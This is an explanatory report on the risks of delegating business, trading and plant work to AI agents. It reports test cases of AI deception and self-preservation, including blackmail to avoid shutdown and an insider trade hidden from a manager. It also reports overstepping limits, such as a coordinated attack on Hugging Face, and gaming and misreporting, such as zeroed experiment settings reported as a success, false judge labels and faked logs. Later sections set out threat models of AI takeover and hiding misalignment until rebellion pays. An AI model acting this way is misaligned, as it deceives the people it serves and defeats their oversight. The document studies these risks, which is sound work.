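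TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links Opus 5's misconduct to its record balance of $11,182. But Opus 5 earned that money in the version of the test without rivals, so cartels and broken truces could not have contributed, though invented quotes may have. In the arena, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400 despite paying $655 in refunds over six games, compared with Opus 5's $8.54. GPT-6 Astra has since broken the record without lying. Strong agents evidently don't need to cheat to do well in this business, though some still do.

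### Why Anthropic's audits looked better

According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This and the vending results could both be accurate, although they seem to conflict, because Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its own earlier models, several of which had also lied to suppliers.

The length of the test matters too. Anthropic's audits rely largely on many separate simulated conversations, whereas a year of Vending-Bench takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A model that deceived someone in one message out of 1,000 would look very honest in a typical audit. Over 3,000 messages, its chance of deceiving someone at least once would be:

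1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Vending-Bench also gives agents more reason to misbehave than most conversations do. An agent that knows it is judged only on its balance may treat suppliers as opponents in a game, much as people bluff at poker without being dishonest in the rest of their lives. Explicit rules can reduce this misbehaviour. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested.

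Agents also respond to the consequences they expect. Opus 5 ignored refund emails after reasoning that this would save money and carry no clear penalty. Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) concluded that the model's restraint came from fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. If that is right, Opus 4.8 would behave worse in a firm that rarely checked its work.

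The models also recognized they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers weren't real. Andon Labs acknowledges this and calls its observations anecdotal. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that today's models can do so reliably. Agents in real shops have mostly made the opposite mistake, giving away discounts and refunds, though most of them were older models.

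### Insider trading, blackmail and sabotage in simulated offices

In 2023 Apollo Research made GPT-4 a trader at a simulated investment firm. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. It then usually hid the tip from its manager and gave a different reason for the trade. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually denied it, although nobody had told it to lie.

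In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

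Anthropic has since reported large improvements on this test, but some of the progress may come from models recognising that they are being tested. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspecting a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model behave better, though Fable 5's reasoning about refunds suggests it can also have the opposite effect.

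In an update, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in more recent models. They ran each model 20 times in three of the scenarios and 90 times in the labelling task.

| Scenario | Misconduct counted | Most frequent | Least frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI laboratory goes ahead with an experiment that its agent objects to | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten models, 0 of 20 each |
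| A founder hides a $35,000 payment to himself from investors | Altering company records to hide it | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0 of 20 each |
| A company publishes a misleading safety claim | Sending confidential information outside | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 0 of 20 each |
| An AI judge labels whether another AI followed its instructions | Giving a false label | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% |

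In the experiment scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro's manager had overruled its objection to the project. In one run the model replaced the approved settings with zeros, so that the procedure had no effect, and then reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked pointed questions before the release. Several other models also interfered with the experiment but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs.

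The founder's agent failed in opposite ways in two runs. In one, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then deleted the payment from a spreadsheet at the founder's request. In the other, it discovered the fraud and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop acting. An owner might welcome that warning if the agent is right, but an agent that acts on a mistaken suspicion could do a lot of damage. Lynch and colleagues think an agent in this position should refuse to help any further and take no other action.

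In the labelling task, AI judges read transcripts in which a Claude model had refused, on ethical grounds, to do what its operator asked. They were told that labelling a transcript non-compliant would train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 falsely labelled the transcripts compliant 74% of the time. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, that rate fell to 3%, although the correct label was the same. With a stricter definition of compliance, the false-label rates of all the Claude judges fell to between 7% and 23%, partly because some declined to answer. An AI reviewer that shares another AI's objection to a task might likewise fail to report what that AI did.

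These rates don't show how often such things happen in real offices, because Lynch and colleagues went looking for failures. They also adjusted the scenarios while testing them on particular models, which makes comparisons between models unfair. A model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. Lynch and colleagues do cite a real case, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to the software library matplotlib.

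### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone on a task that involved exploiting a software flaw. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited, which their creators had not realised. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for one another.

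METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and they ran their own code on its servers.

METR concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas The Decoder reported that they did it to steal solutions to the tasks. The agents had already found a way to generate the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

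Cooperation made the agents more capable and less restrained. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the message board while it was active, and others passed on parts of their work. Agents acting as recruiters pressed agents with little chance of success to run experiments that would ruin their own tasks but help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but cited helping their peers as a reason to join. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

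An owner who tests agents one at a time may not learn how they behave in a group, because an agent that would never start an attack alone may join one that hundreds of others have already begun. The records were not fully reliable either, since about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries. All the faking METR saw was small in scale, but more sophisticated faking would have been harder to find.

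The case is a limited guide to ordinary business. The evaluation was about hacking, and the main model involved was unusually persistent and unreleased. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent only six days at OpenAI, relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and could not question the model. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential material. However, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

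### What to expect in a company, a fund and a plant

The evidence applies most directly to companies. An agent that buys, sells and answers complaints has many chances to tell small, profitable lies that nobody checks. An agent that makes 4,000 decisions a day and deceives someone in one of every 10,000 will do so about every two and a half days. Owners can lower the rate by setting explicit rules and counting unpaid refunds as debts rather than savings. Agents that can message competitors are a greater concern, because a price agreement between two agents could break the law before any manager knew of it. The fraud scenario also shows that an agent may serve a dishonest manager at the owners' expense.

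An agent trading for a fund can hide its reasons for a trade much more easily than the trade itself. Brokers and administrators record every purchase, but GPT-4's false explanation to its manager would have looked like any other research note. Keeping inside information away from the agent is therefore safer than asking it afterwards whether it used any.

No one has run a comparable test in a chemical plant, so predictions there are less certain. A plant agent has no customers to mislead, and sensors make it harder to fake the amount of product. But an owner could accidentally recreate the conditions of the OpenAI evaluation, for example by demanding both a month without alarms and more output than the equipment can deliver. An agent with permission to change the alarm settings could then prevent alarms by raising the temperature that triggers them. The closest parallel is Gemini 3.1 Pro's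 false report of a successful experiment, which the project lead discovered only because she asked exactly which settings the run had used.

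## Sudden failures that spread between automated systems

Automated systems can do great damage within minutes even if none of them cheats or has a hidden goal. For example, one trading program's sales can push a price down, other programs react within a fraction of a second, and the first program then reacts to them. A person who notices the trouble still has to work out which system is causing it and how to stop it. The two best-documented cases come from American financial markets, and both started with programs that followed fixed rules rather than with AI.

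### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the findings by staff of the two US regulators of share and futures trading.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the value of orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen to $2.65 billion from nearly $6 billion that morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The program was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell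 as many contracts, using human traders and programs that took account of the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. Together they rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so at 2:41 they began to resell them, and the price fell by 3% in four minutes. These resales raised the trading volume, which made the company's program sell faster.

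A simplified calculation shows why the 9% rule was less cautious than it looked. Suppose ordinary trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands m times. Total volume V then settles where:

V = B + 0.09 × m × V, or V = B / (1 − 0.09m)

If each contract changes hands once, volume settles at 10% above normal. If each changes hands five times, volume settles at 82% above normal, and if each changes hands ten times, it settles at ten times the normal level. Above about 11 trades per contract, volume and sales keep growing until something interrupts them.

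Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price soon began to recover, although the company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

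By then the fall had spread to individual shares, because some firms had been buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programs that stopped trading automatically after a sudden price move. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they left some shares with no serious buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Staff at the firms checked that their data were right and started trading again, and most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

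The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment, while the firms' own pauses did harm because they removed buyers as others kept selling. After the 2010 findings, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he planned to cancel.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost control of its own system through its own mistakes alone. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order against the company by its regulator, the SEC, traces the failure back nine years.

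One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when it had completed an order, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

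Starting at about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without a working check for when to stop. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

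Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg too. Disconnecting the whole system would have ended the losses, but the staff had no instructions on when to do so.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the program that sent the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. At its average trading rate, it would have passed the limit in about one second. The screen that managers watched did not display the limits and was slow to update.

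Knight lost more than $460 million, above its first estimate of $440 million, and merged with a rival the following year. Its trades made up over half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. Other firms' systems did not start a wider collapse, and the loss fell mainly on Knight. Ten months before, the company had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system used test data in live trading. It had fixed that system without checking whether others could fail in a similar way.

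### Why shared models could make this worse

Markets recover when some traders disagree with the ones who are selling. If many firms use AI to trade, they will disagree less the more closely their systems' errors match.

Suppose n firms each use an AI system to estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance s², so a typical error is about s. The correlation between any two firms' errors is r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of the n errors adds them up and divides by n. Its variance is therefore 1/n² times the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) shared terms of r × s², which simplifies to:

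s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

The table gives the square root of this, the typical size of the average error.

| Correlation between firms' errors | 10 firms | 100 firms | 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32s | 0.10s | 0.01s |
| 0.1 | 0.44s | 0.33s | 0.32s |
| 0.3 | 0.61s | 0.55s | 0.55s |
| 0.6 | 0.80s | 0.78s | 0.77s |

If firms' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and each firm's typical error is s, the average of 100 firms is typically wrong by 0.55s, about the same as for three independent firms. Adding another 9,900 firms barely changes this. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 100 firms' average will be wrong by more than s about once in 14 times. With independent errors, this would practically never happen.

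Several things could raise the correlation. Firms may rent the same few models, and different models learn from much of the same text. Their agents also read the same headlines and prices at almost the same time. That may be why even the Opus agents that could not communicate all bought TSMC in the October trading test. A single news article with hidden instructions could also mislead every agent that read it.

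Regulators do not know how high the correlation is in real markets. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, told the G20 in October 2025 that market correlations were among the risks "particularly difficult to monitor" because data were scarce (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

### Experiments on herding and collusion

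Automated traders can act together without sharing a model or exchanging messages. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market in which a few algorithms repeatedly received private information about what an asset was worth. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running score for each action in each situation. Heavy buying on good news pushes up the price for everyone, so the group earns most if each member buys modestly. The algorithms learned to do this and made more money than they would have by competing.

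How they learned it depended on the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored short-term news, the last price showed whether anyone had traded heavily. The algorithms traded modestly after a moderate price move. After a large one they all traded heavily, which punished anyone who had done so earlier, though nobody had programmed them to do this.

In noisier markets, prices carried too little information for that to work, but the algorithms still ended up colluding because they learned badly. If a heavy trade lost money through bad luck, the algorithm lowered that trade's score and rarely tried it again, so it never discovered that such trades usually made money. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

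Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which the study itself rules out. He has a point about the word, and it matters legally because antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. But other investors lose money either way, and a regulator who read all the algorithms' messages would find no agreement. The study is weaker evidence about crashes, since modest trading is the opposite of a rush to sell. More worryingly, one large price move made all the algorithms trade heavily at once.

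Language models may be less prone to herding, in which many investors make the same move at once and turn a fall into a crash. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a study by four economists at the European Central Bank, who simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund before others did. Q-learning agents tended either all to stay or all to leave, and sometimes left when the fund's condition did not justify it. Agents built on language models avoided these needless withdrawals. They made different predictions about what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed. This made withdrawals harder to predict but reduced herding.

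This is the best evidence that AI could make markets calmer, but it conflicts with how language models have traded shares. In Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, the agents had sold most of their shares by the bottom of the market. Their sales could not affect the historical prices, but if such agents had managed a large part of the real market, they would have deepened the fall. The two results may differ because Wang's agents were reacting to falling prices and bad news, while the fund investors mainly had to guess what others would do.

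### What financial authorities expect

The authorities see AI trading more as a growing risk than a present one. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could worsen price swings in a crisis. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check everything agents do.

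Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, but the Bank disagreed and said it was already running simulations (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). It is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has since warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

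The Financial Stability Board (2025) has focused on financial firms' dependence on a few critical AI suppliers. Oezcan (2025), a member of its secretariat, said in November 2025 that AI had not yet transformed finance and that existing rules already covered many of the weaknesses. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to improve risk management and make trading easier, but also to make markets faster and more volatile under stress.

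### Why most cascades stop

Selling by investors amplified several market falls in 2026, but none brought down the wider financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) describes a sharp drop in AI companies' shares after the US midterm elections, which hedge funds made worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, funds that use borrowed money to multiply daily gains also made falls in share prices worse. These funds follow a rule as mechanical as the 9% rule of 2010. If a fund has $100 of its own money and holds $200 of shares, a 10% fall reduces the shares to $180 and the fund's own money to $80. To hold shares worth twice its own money again, the fund must sell $20 of them into a falling market.

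The Bank found that these falls had little effect on other markets and that British banks had enough capital to absorb losses. The flash crash ended quickly because it started with a clumsy sale rather than bad news about companies. Buyers who knew roughly what the shares were worth could step in once they had time to think. The 2008 financial crisis lasted much longer because banks had lost money on mortgages, which a pause in trading could not recover.

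Delegating investment to AI could remove some of this protection. In 2010, people outside the loop could judge that a well-known company's shares were worth more than a penny. If nearly all large investors relied on similar models, a false signal could mislead buyers as well as sellers. Somebody would probably still buy at an obviously absurd price, but might not at a price 15% too low.

### From markets to suppliers and plants

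A market crash usually reaches factories through credit, slowly enough for managers to respond. Lenders become cautious, a company cannot borrow, and some weeks later it pays its suppliers late.

Automated purchasing could spread disruptions between companies faster. Suppose each firm's agent treats a rise in sales as the start of a trend and raises its orders by twice that percentage. A shop that sells 5% more then orders 10% more from its wholesaler, which orders 20% more from a manufacturer, which orders 40% more from a chemical plant. Supply chain researchers call this amplification the bullwhip effect. People typically take weeks to pass such orders along, but agents could do so in an afternoon.

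Goods move much more slowly than orders, so firms could often cancel orders before anyone made or shipped too much. Warehouse stocks also help. The danger is greater if an agent at the plant can raise production in response to orders, because the pipes and vessels may be too small for the higher output, as they were in Schweidtmann's capacity test.

A failure seems more likely to spread from finance to industry through a shared supplier, because the fault would not have to travel from firm to firm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. In its November record, the Bank of England cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as evidence that trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once, and it expects AI to make firms more dependent on shared providers.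 If one model ran trading desks, purchasing departments and plant control rooms, a bad update could disrupt all of them together.

Plants whose safety interlocks work independently of the model, as they did in Yokogawa's trial at JSR, should shut down safely. But if many stopped at once, their customers could run short of chemicals such as the chlorine that treats drinking water. Restarting a large plant can take days, and operators need to be especially careful while they do it, because temperatures and pressures are changing and some of the usual automatic controls may be off.

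## The argument that delegation could end in human disempowerment

The flash crash of 2010 ended because an exchange's safeguard and some calm buyers could intervene from outside the failing programs. Christiano's main argument about AI risk concerns a world without such outside checks, where AI systems run the firms, markets and plants and other AI systems monitor them. If most of these systems were misaligned in the same way, people could quickly lose control of them all after years in which nothing seemed wrong.

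### Christiano's argument

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) described the route to catastrophe he thought most likely. He said he could drop almost any one part of the story and some risk would remain.

In this story, AI spreads widely through the economy before anything bad happens. AI systems design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most of the world's code, make most trades and run most investment firms. People in these fields depend on AI for information about what is going on and for advice.

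Few people then understand the fields. The AI systems have seen far more data than any person could, they think faster, and there are many more of them. Today an engineer who deploys AI in a factory has to learn about the factory first, but AI will probably take over that job too. Christiano doesn't think this ignorance is bad in itself. He has little idea how an Amazon warehouse works but trusts that somebody does, whereas in his scenario no human does.

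People who can't judge a decision can still judge its result, so they increasingly train AI systems on outcomes. They also leave AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI, much of law enforcement, and even warfare, where decisions have to be quick.

Christiano expects good futures to look like this too, with AI systems eventually able to take over if they all wanted to. In 2023 he thought that point was still some way off, and that people would probably be fine even if every system trained with deep learning turned against them at once.

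The most disputed part of the argument is whether AI systems would want to take power from people. Christiano gave two reasons why they might, and called both plausible. One is reward hacking taken to its limit. A system that people score on results can flatter them, write code that fools their tests, fake the logs, or tamper with a server so that nobody can find out what happened. If AI systems had taken all power from people, nobody could come back and lower their scores. Penalties for smaller tricks could teach a system either to stop cheating or to cheat only when nobody can correct it, and Christiano doesn't know which.

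The other reason is deceptive alignment, in which a system has some unrelated goal but behaves well in training because it expects its developers to change it if it doesn't.

An audience member suggested training a system to treat each score as evidence of what people want rather than something to maximise. Such a system would gain nothing by corrupting the scores. Christiano replied that this depends on giving it the right starting assumptions about what people want and the right rule for interpreting the evidence.

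The last premise is that AI failures would be correlated. A single misaligned system is usually not a serious problem in this scenario, because the others would oppose or report it. Suppose 1,000 AI systems run the most important institutions and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, about 100 will be misaligned, and the probability that more than half are misaligned is practically zero. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are misaligned.

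| What the argument needs | The situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI runs most firms, funds and factories | AI agents run some shops, small online firms and funds, and AI controls parts of a few plants |
| Few people understand the work | People still understand it, but often approve AI agents' actions without checking them |
| AI does most of the monitoring of AI | This is becoming normal in programming, and remains rare in plants |
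| Many systems would take power if they could | Models lie and cheat in tests, but no known agent has tried to take over permanently |
| Most systems fail in the same way | Nobody has measured this, though a few companies supply most of the strongest models |

### Why control could be lost all at once

Suppose a misaligned system would gain G from a successful takeover and lose L if it joined one that failed, because people would then shut it down or retrain it. If p is the probability of success, joining pays only when:

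p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

If a misaligned system would lose four times as much from a failed takeover as it would gain from a successful one, it gains on average from trying only when its chance of success is above 80%. Until then, it does best by behaving exactly as an aligned system would, so people could not tell the two apart from a clean record, even one lasting many years.

The probability that a rebellion succeeds depends mostly on what the other systems do. Christiano describes two stable situations. In one, people are basically in control, and each system does its job because the others would crush it if it rebelled. In the other, people have lost control, and no system fears being crushed, because the others have rebelled too. He compares this to a human revolt or coup, which few people want to join until they expect many others to join.

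A war could tip the world from one situation to the other by making it harder for people to notice and fix problems. So could a few systems that start behaving strangely and convince others that people are losing control. Systems might also tell each other that the time has come.

A very small difference can decide whether one AI system's action spreads to the rest. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described an imaginary riot, and his example applies equally well to 100 AI systems. One system acts whatever the others do, one acts after seeing one other act, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up acting. But if the system that needed to see one other act needs to see two instead, the first system acts alone. An inspector comparing the two groups beforehand would find them almost identical.

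Christiano adds that the situation becomes less stable as AI grows more powerful, because fewer systems would then be enough to overpower people.

One critic of an earlier version of the argument replied that the AI systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from chaos, so they have reason to police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at the same time, but that doesn't make such an event likely. Another reader countered with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without any elaborate agreement. However, the warlords then fought one another for years. AI systems that did the same might give people a chance to regain control, or might do enormous damage.

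Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI agents would act together. The price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena kept collapsing because an agent could profit immediately by betraying the others. In the Hugging Face break-in, most of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. That looks more like Christiano's cascade, although all of these agents belonged to OpenAI and were in the same evaluation.

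### Two other versions of the story

In a 2019 essay, Christiano also described a slower failure, resembling gradual disempowerment, in which no AI has to seek power. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages win a person's vote, but it cannot test in the same way whether that vote will help create the society the person wants. AI would help more with the first kind of goal than with the second. Companies would get better at reporting profits and police forces at reducing reported crime, whether or not anyone was better off. People would correct the measures when they noticed a problem, until the corrections became too complicated for them to understand. Many people would grow richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

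The essay's other scenario is closer to the 2023 talk. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking, and some of them may seek influence. Those would score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Developers who promoted the systems that seemed most honest would also reward systems that were good at seeming honest. Christiano expected some isolated failures, such as an automated company running off with its money. But if people dealt with small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to change course. Eventually a crisis would set off failures in so many systems that people could not recover. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders finding that their orders were not carried out.

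Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a scenario that focuses on the companies. At first, customer service AIs misbehave in small ways, the companies train them not to, and complaints fall. Later, companies ask AI to find new trading strategies or design a best-selling car. Some AIs fake data to make their inventions look better, and others make money by breaking into bank accounts. The companies penalise the misbehaviour they catch, and incidents become extremely rare.

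In one conversation, a manager takes this as proof that an even larger model would be safer. A colleague worries that the AIs have just become better at not getting caught. Nobody can settle the question by examining the models, and competitors are close behind, so the company goes ahead. AIs come to manage large firms' finances, write their business plans, help draft laws and control fleets of drones. Eventually they run whole companies and countries, perhaps through people they have bribed or threatened.

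Christiano's talk explains why misaligned systems might act together, while Karnofsky's scenario explains why firms would give them so much authority despite the warnings.

A reader objected that ordinary engineering could prevent much of this. A trading firm could use one program to forecast prices, another to choose trades within the client's risk limits and a third to place the orders, and none would need the ability to hack. Karnofsky replied that this takes more work than giving one general agent a browser and a goal. He argued that firms will do the extra work while agents are unreliable but will be tempted to skip it as agents improve. So far, programmers have behaved much as he feared, with many Claude Code users switching off permission checks. Plant operators have been more careful, as in Yokogawa's trial, which kept its safety interlocks in place.

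### From economic control to physical control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written while he worked at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith listed ways in which a misaligned AI could turn one kind of power into another. For example, it could use money to rent computers and hire people, or use automated factories to make things that people would refuse to make. Running companies, managing investments and operating chemical plants would each give it a different kind of power.

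| Job | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running a company | Staff, contracts, premises, and a legal business that makes unusual purchases look normal | Protection from police, courts and owners |
| Managing investments | Money, votes at other companies, and influence over who can borrow | Anything physical; banks and courts can freeze accounts |
| Designing plants and machines | Materials, factories, and eventually robots and weapons that software controls | Land, energy and people to build and repair things |

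The first step, using money to get computing power, is easy but achieves less than it might seem to. If a copy of a strong model costs $10 an hour to run, a company with a profit of $10 million a year could afford a million hours, or about 114 copies working day and night. That would help a fraudster a great deal, but it would not threaten a government. To do that, an AI would need billions of dollars, stolen computing power, or control of many companies at once. Building its own supply of chips would be harder still, because a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes a long time to build.

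An AI could also pay people to work for it, including people willing to break the law, and persuade or blackmail others. But human helpers can change their minds or go to the police. Automated factories and power grids are easier for an AI to control, and Carlsmith thinks robots and flexible manufacturing would be especially important because an AI could use them to make many other things.

Control of infrastructure would then give AI systems leverage over people. If they ran the power grid, the water supply and the payment system, a government that tried to shut them down would risk cutting its own citizens off from these services. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Christiano said people would find it hard to take the work back because there might be nobody else able to do it as efficiently, and because the AI systems might by then control the means of replacing them.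 He imagined ten bad AI employees for every human, some of them in the armed forces. People would still be nominally in charge, but their instructions would achieve nothing.

The weakest step in the argument is from owning things to controlling armed force. A government can usually close a company, freeze a fund or cut the power to a plant, however clever the AI in charge is. An AI that killed or starved the people who run its power stations and repair its computers would also destroy itself, unless robots could take over their work. In late 2026, people still do most of this work. The argument therefore depends on either far more automation of physical work, including military work, or a large number of people willing to cooperate with the AI.

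AI systems might not need force until very late. Carlsmith notes that they could gain most of their power by providing valuable goods and services, and governments have little reason to close a company that does this.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to give their own probabilities for the premises.

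| Premise, to come true by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | All premises so far | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at work such as engineering or business strategy | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
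| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

His estimate is the product of the six numbers:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that the estimate was unstable. His central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using optimistic or pessimistic numbers for every premise gave a range of 0.1% to 40%. He later announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, so he now works for a company with a stake in the question.

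The superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%. Multiplying their answers for the separate premises gives only 0.2%, probably because answers combined across different people need not multiply to their combined answer for the whole. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. They gave a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power, compared with his 40%. Substituting that one figure cuts his overall estimate to about 0.6%. That premise also covers the step from economic to physical control, where the argument is weakest.

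Progress since 2021 affects the first two premises most. Anyone who now considers both certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets about 10%.

Some critics think that splitting the argument into steps makes the result too low, because people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100% and each added step lowers the product. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and got about the same answer, 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 4.6%, but he was already used to the longer version, which may have influenced his estimates. In a related objection, Eli Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*, argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith should have asked how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how likely it is to avoid catastrophe. Under Carlsmith's framing, a world that reaches 2070 with powerful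 AI it still cannot trust counts as a success.

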